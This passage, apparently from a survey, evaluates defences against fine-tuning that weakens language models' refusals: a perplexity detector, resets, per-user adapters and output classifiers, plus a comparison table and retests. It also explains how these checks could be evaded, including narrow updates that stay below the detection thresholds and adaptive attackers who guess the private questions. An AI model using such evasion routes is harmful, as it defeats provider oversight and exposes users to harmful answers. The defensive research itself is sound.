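The detector relies on a private set of 100 harmful questions qᵢ from JailbreakBench, each with a short target text tᵢ that begins to comply. For each pair, the provider calculates the drop in perplexity, the measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

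Dᵢ = PPL(tᵢ | qᵢ, θ) − PPL(tᵢ | qᵢ, θ′).

It then summarises the 100 drops with Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

d = (mean of D) / (standard deviation of D).

If d exceeds a threshold set for that model, the provider flags the update. The thresholds were 0.56 for Llama 3 8B, 0.66 for Gemma 7B, 0.77 for Qwen3 8B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. For example, a mean drop of 8 with a standard deviation of 10 gives d = 0.8, which exceeds the threshold for every model except Qwen2.5 1.5B.

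The researchers tested the detector on few-shot updates with LoRA adapters and five gradient steps. The attacks used harmful examples from two datasets, and the benign updates used ordinary instructions from Alpaca or problems from a maths dataset. They set the thresholds on half of the updates and tested the detector on the other half, which contained 49 attacks and 50 benign updates per model. The detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of each model's benign updates, with no false alarms for two of the models.

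These results are promising, but the samples are small. Even with no misses in 49 attacks, the detector's true miss rate for a model could be as high as 5.9% at 95% confidence. The test also favoured the detector, because the attacks trained the models to begin their responses by complying with harmful requests, and the detector measures how likely such openings have become.

Updates with a narrow effect would be harder to detect. Suppose an update lowers perplexity by 50 on ten of the 100 questions and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean drop is 5 and the standard deviation is 15, so d is 0.33, below all four thresholds. The updates in Feng and colleagues' sessions had a narrow effect, mostly raising compliance with the session's own request.

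Antonelli and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and try to avoid it. They expect that an attacker could probably avoid it by learning or guessing the private questions, or by adding a penalty to the training loss that limits changes on a similar public set of questions. A chat user can't change the loss but can choose the training examples.

The false-alarm rate depends on how the updates were labelled. The researchers labelled them by the source of their data and did not check whether those labelled benign had weakened refusal. If an Alpaca update did weaken refusal, the results would count missing it as a correct decision and catching it as a false alarm. The labels could therefore hide the same updates that a filter on the training text would miss.

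This probably had little effect on the reported numbers, since a few ordinary examples rarely weaken refusal. It would matter more for data like Guan and colleagues' outliers, which were harmless examples that did as much damage as openly harmful ones. A better test would include such examples and sort the updates by how much each changed the model's attack success rate.

The detector needs two passes over 200 short texts, and a provider could run the pass with the original weights in advance. Half of the texts are maths questions with answers that the original model wrote. The researchers also tracked perplexity on these, but the detection rule doesn't use it. A sharp rise in perplexity on the maths texts could serve as a second alarm for updates that damage the model in general. The detector might otherwise miss these updates because they also make harmful text harder to predict.

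### Protection outside the weights

Resetting the weights after each request adds little overhead, protects later users and prevents gradual erosion of refusal. But the reset happens after the model has given the harmful answer, so Antonelli and colleagues' attacks succeeded despite it. A reset also leaves the updated model's earlier replies in the conversation, and in Feng and colleagues' sessions those replies made the model more likely to comply later.

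Giving each user a separate adapter prevents one user's updates from weakening refusal for everyone else, as long as the provider never merges the adapters. The main drawback is the extra storage. Attackers can still weaken refusal in their own adapters and then send the model any number of requests. If an ordinary user's adapter trains on a malicious document, that user's later sessions can also be affected.

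A frozen classifier can check each answer before the user sees it. No update changes the classifier's weights, so it still works when the model has stopped refusing. The attack experiments offer some indirect support, because they used such a classifier to count successes. In Antonelli and colleagues' main results, Llama 3 70B judged the answer from every successful attack harmful, so it could have blocked all of them. But it is far larger than most of the models it would guard. It also wrongly flagged 21 harmless answers among the 300 labelled ones from JailbreakBench, and an attacker could search for harmful answers that it misses.

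Aliev and colleagues compared HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier with 12 billion parameters. They report failure rates for Llama Guard of 6.5% and 6.7% on two sets of harmful prompts and 53.6% on a third, against 0.1% or less for HyperSafe. The comparison seems to mix two measures. HyperSafe's figures are the share of prompts that led to harmful answers. The 53.6% must be the share of prompts that Llama Guard failed to flag, because the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of the third set with no filter. HyperSafe was also trained on other prompts from that set.

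Like the prompt-level defences against many-shot jailbreaking, a classifier doesn't change the updated weights. It can block harmful answers, but it can't stop the model from refusing harmless requests that it answered before the update.

### How the methods compare

The table gives one main result for each method. The studies used different models, data and judges, so the rates show how much each defence helped in its own test but can't be used to rank the defences.

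| Defence | Harmful answers, without → with | Added cost | Test on inference-time updates | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample selection | 36.7% → 10.2% | 51% more computation | No | Harmful examples with ordinary gradients |
| Safety replay | 76.7% → 2.3% | Safety examples at each step | No | Mostly harmful data |
| Projection of conflicts | 76.7% → 16.6% | A safety gradient at each step | No | Large steps |
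| Limit on the worst cases | 54.6% → 34.0% | Steps take twice as long | No | Requests unlike the safety examples |
| SafeAnchor | Safety score 43.6 → 85.2 | Steps take 18% longer, plus minutes per subject | No | Slow loss over many subjects |
| Weight and activation constraints | 52.5% → 10.8% | An autoencoder, and harmful prompts at each step | No | High learning rates |
| Adapter correction | 60.6% → 1.7% | One calculation per adapter | No | Updates that reverse safety training |
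| Side network | 22.4% → 0.1% | 3–4% more parameters, 50 sample prompts | No | Disguised requests |
| Perplexity detector | Caught all attacks, at most 2% false alarms | Two passes over 200 short texts | Yes | Narrow updates, adaptive attackers |
| Reset | No figure | Very little | Yes | The current answer or session |
| Separate adapters | No figure | Storage for each user | Single sessions only | The user's own later sessions |
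| Output classifier | No figure | A second model checks every answer | Only as a judge | Harmful answers it misses |

Researchers who retest other people's defences often get much worse results. Lisa, a method that alternates between the user's data and safety data, is one example. With Llama-2-7B and maths data, Alssum and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8% even though 10% of the data was harmful, while Peng and colleagues measured 26.3% with benign data only. In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, SafeLoRA, an earlier form of adapter correction, left an ASR of 62.1% on Llama and 4.0% on Gemma.

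Entesari and Fazlyab ran the harshest retest, trying seven earlier defences on data that was half harmful. Vaccine and Booster, which try to harden a model before fine-tuning, did worse on Qwen-3.5-4B than no defence. On the film-review task, 68.8% of answers were harmful with Vaccine and 66.5% with Booster, compared with 54.6% with no defence. SafeLoRA kept harmful answers near their starting level but largely prevented the model from learning maths, with an accuracy of 13.5% compared with 63.3% for undefended training. All of these retests were run by researchers proposing a rival method, who may have tuned their own more carefully.

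No retest involved an attacker who designed training data to defeat a particular defence. The closest evidence is Xie and colleagues' overfitting attack, which succeeded despite the penalty on changes to a model's first few output tokens.
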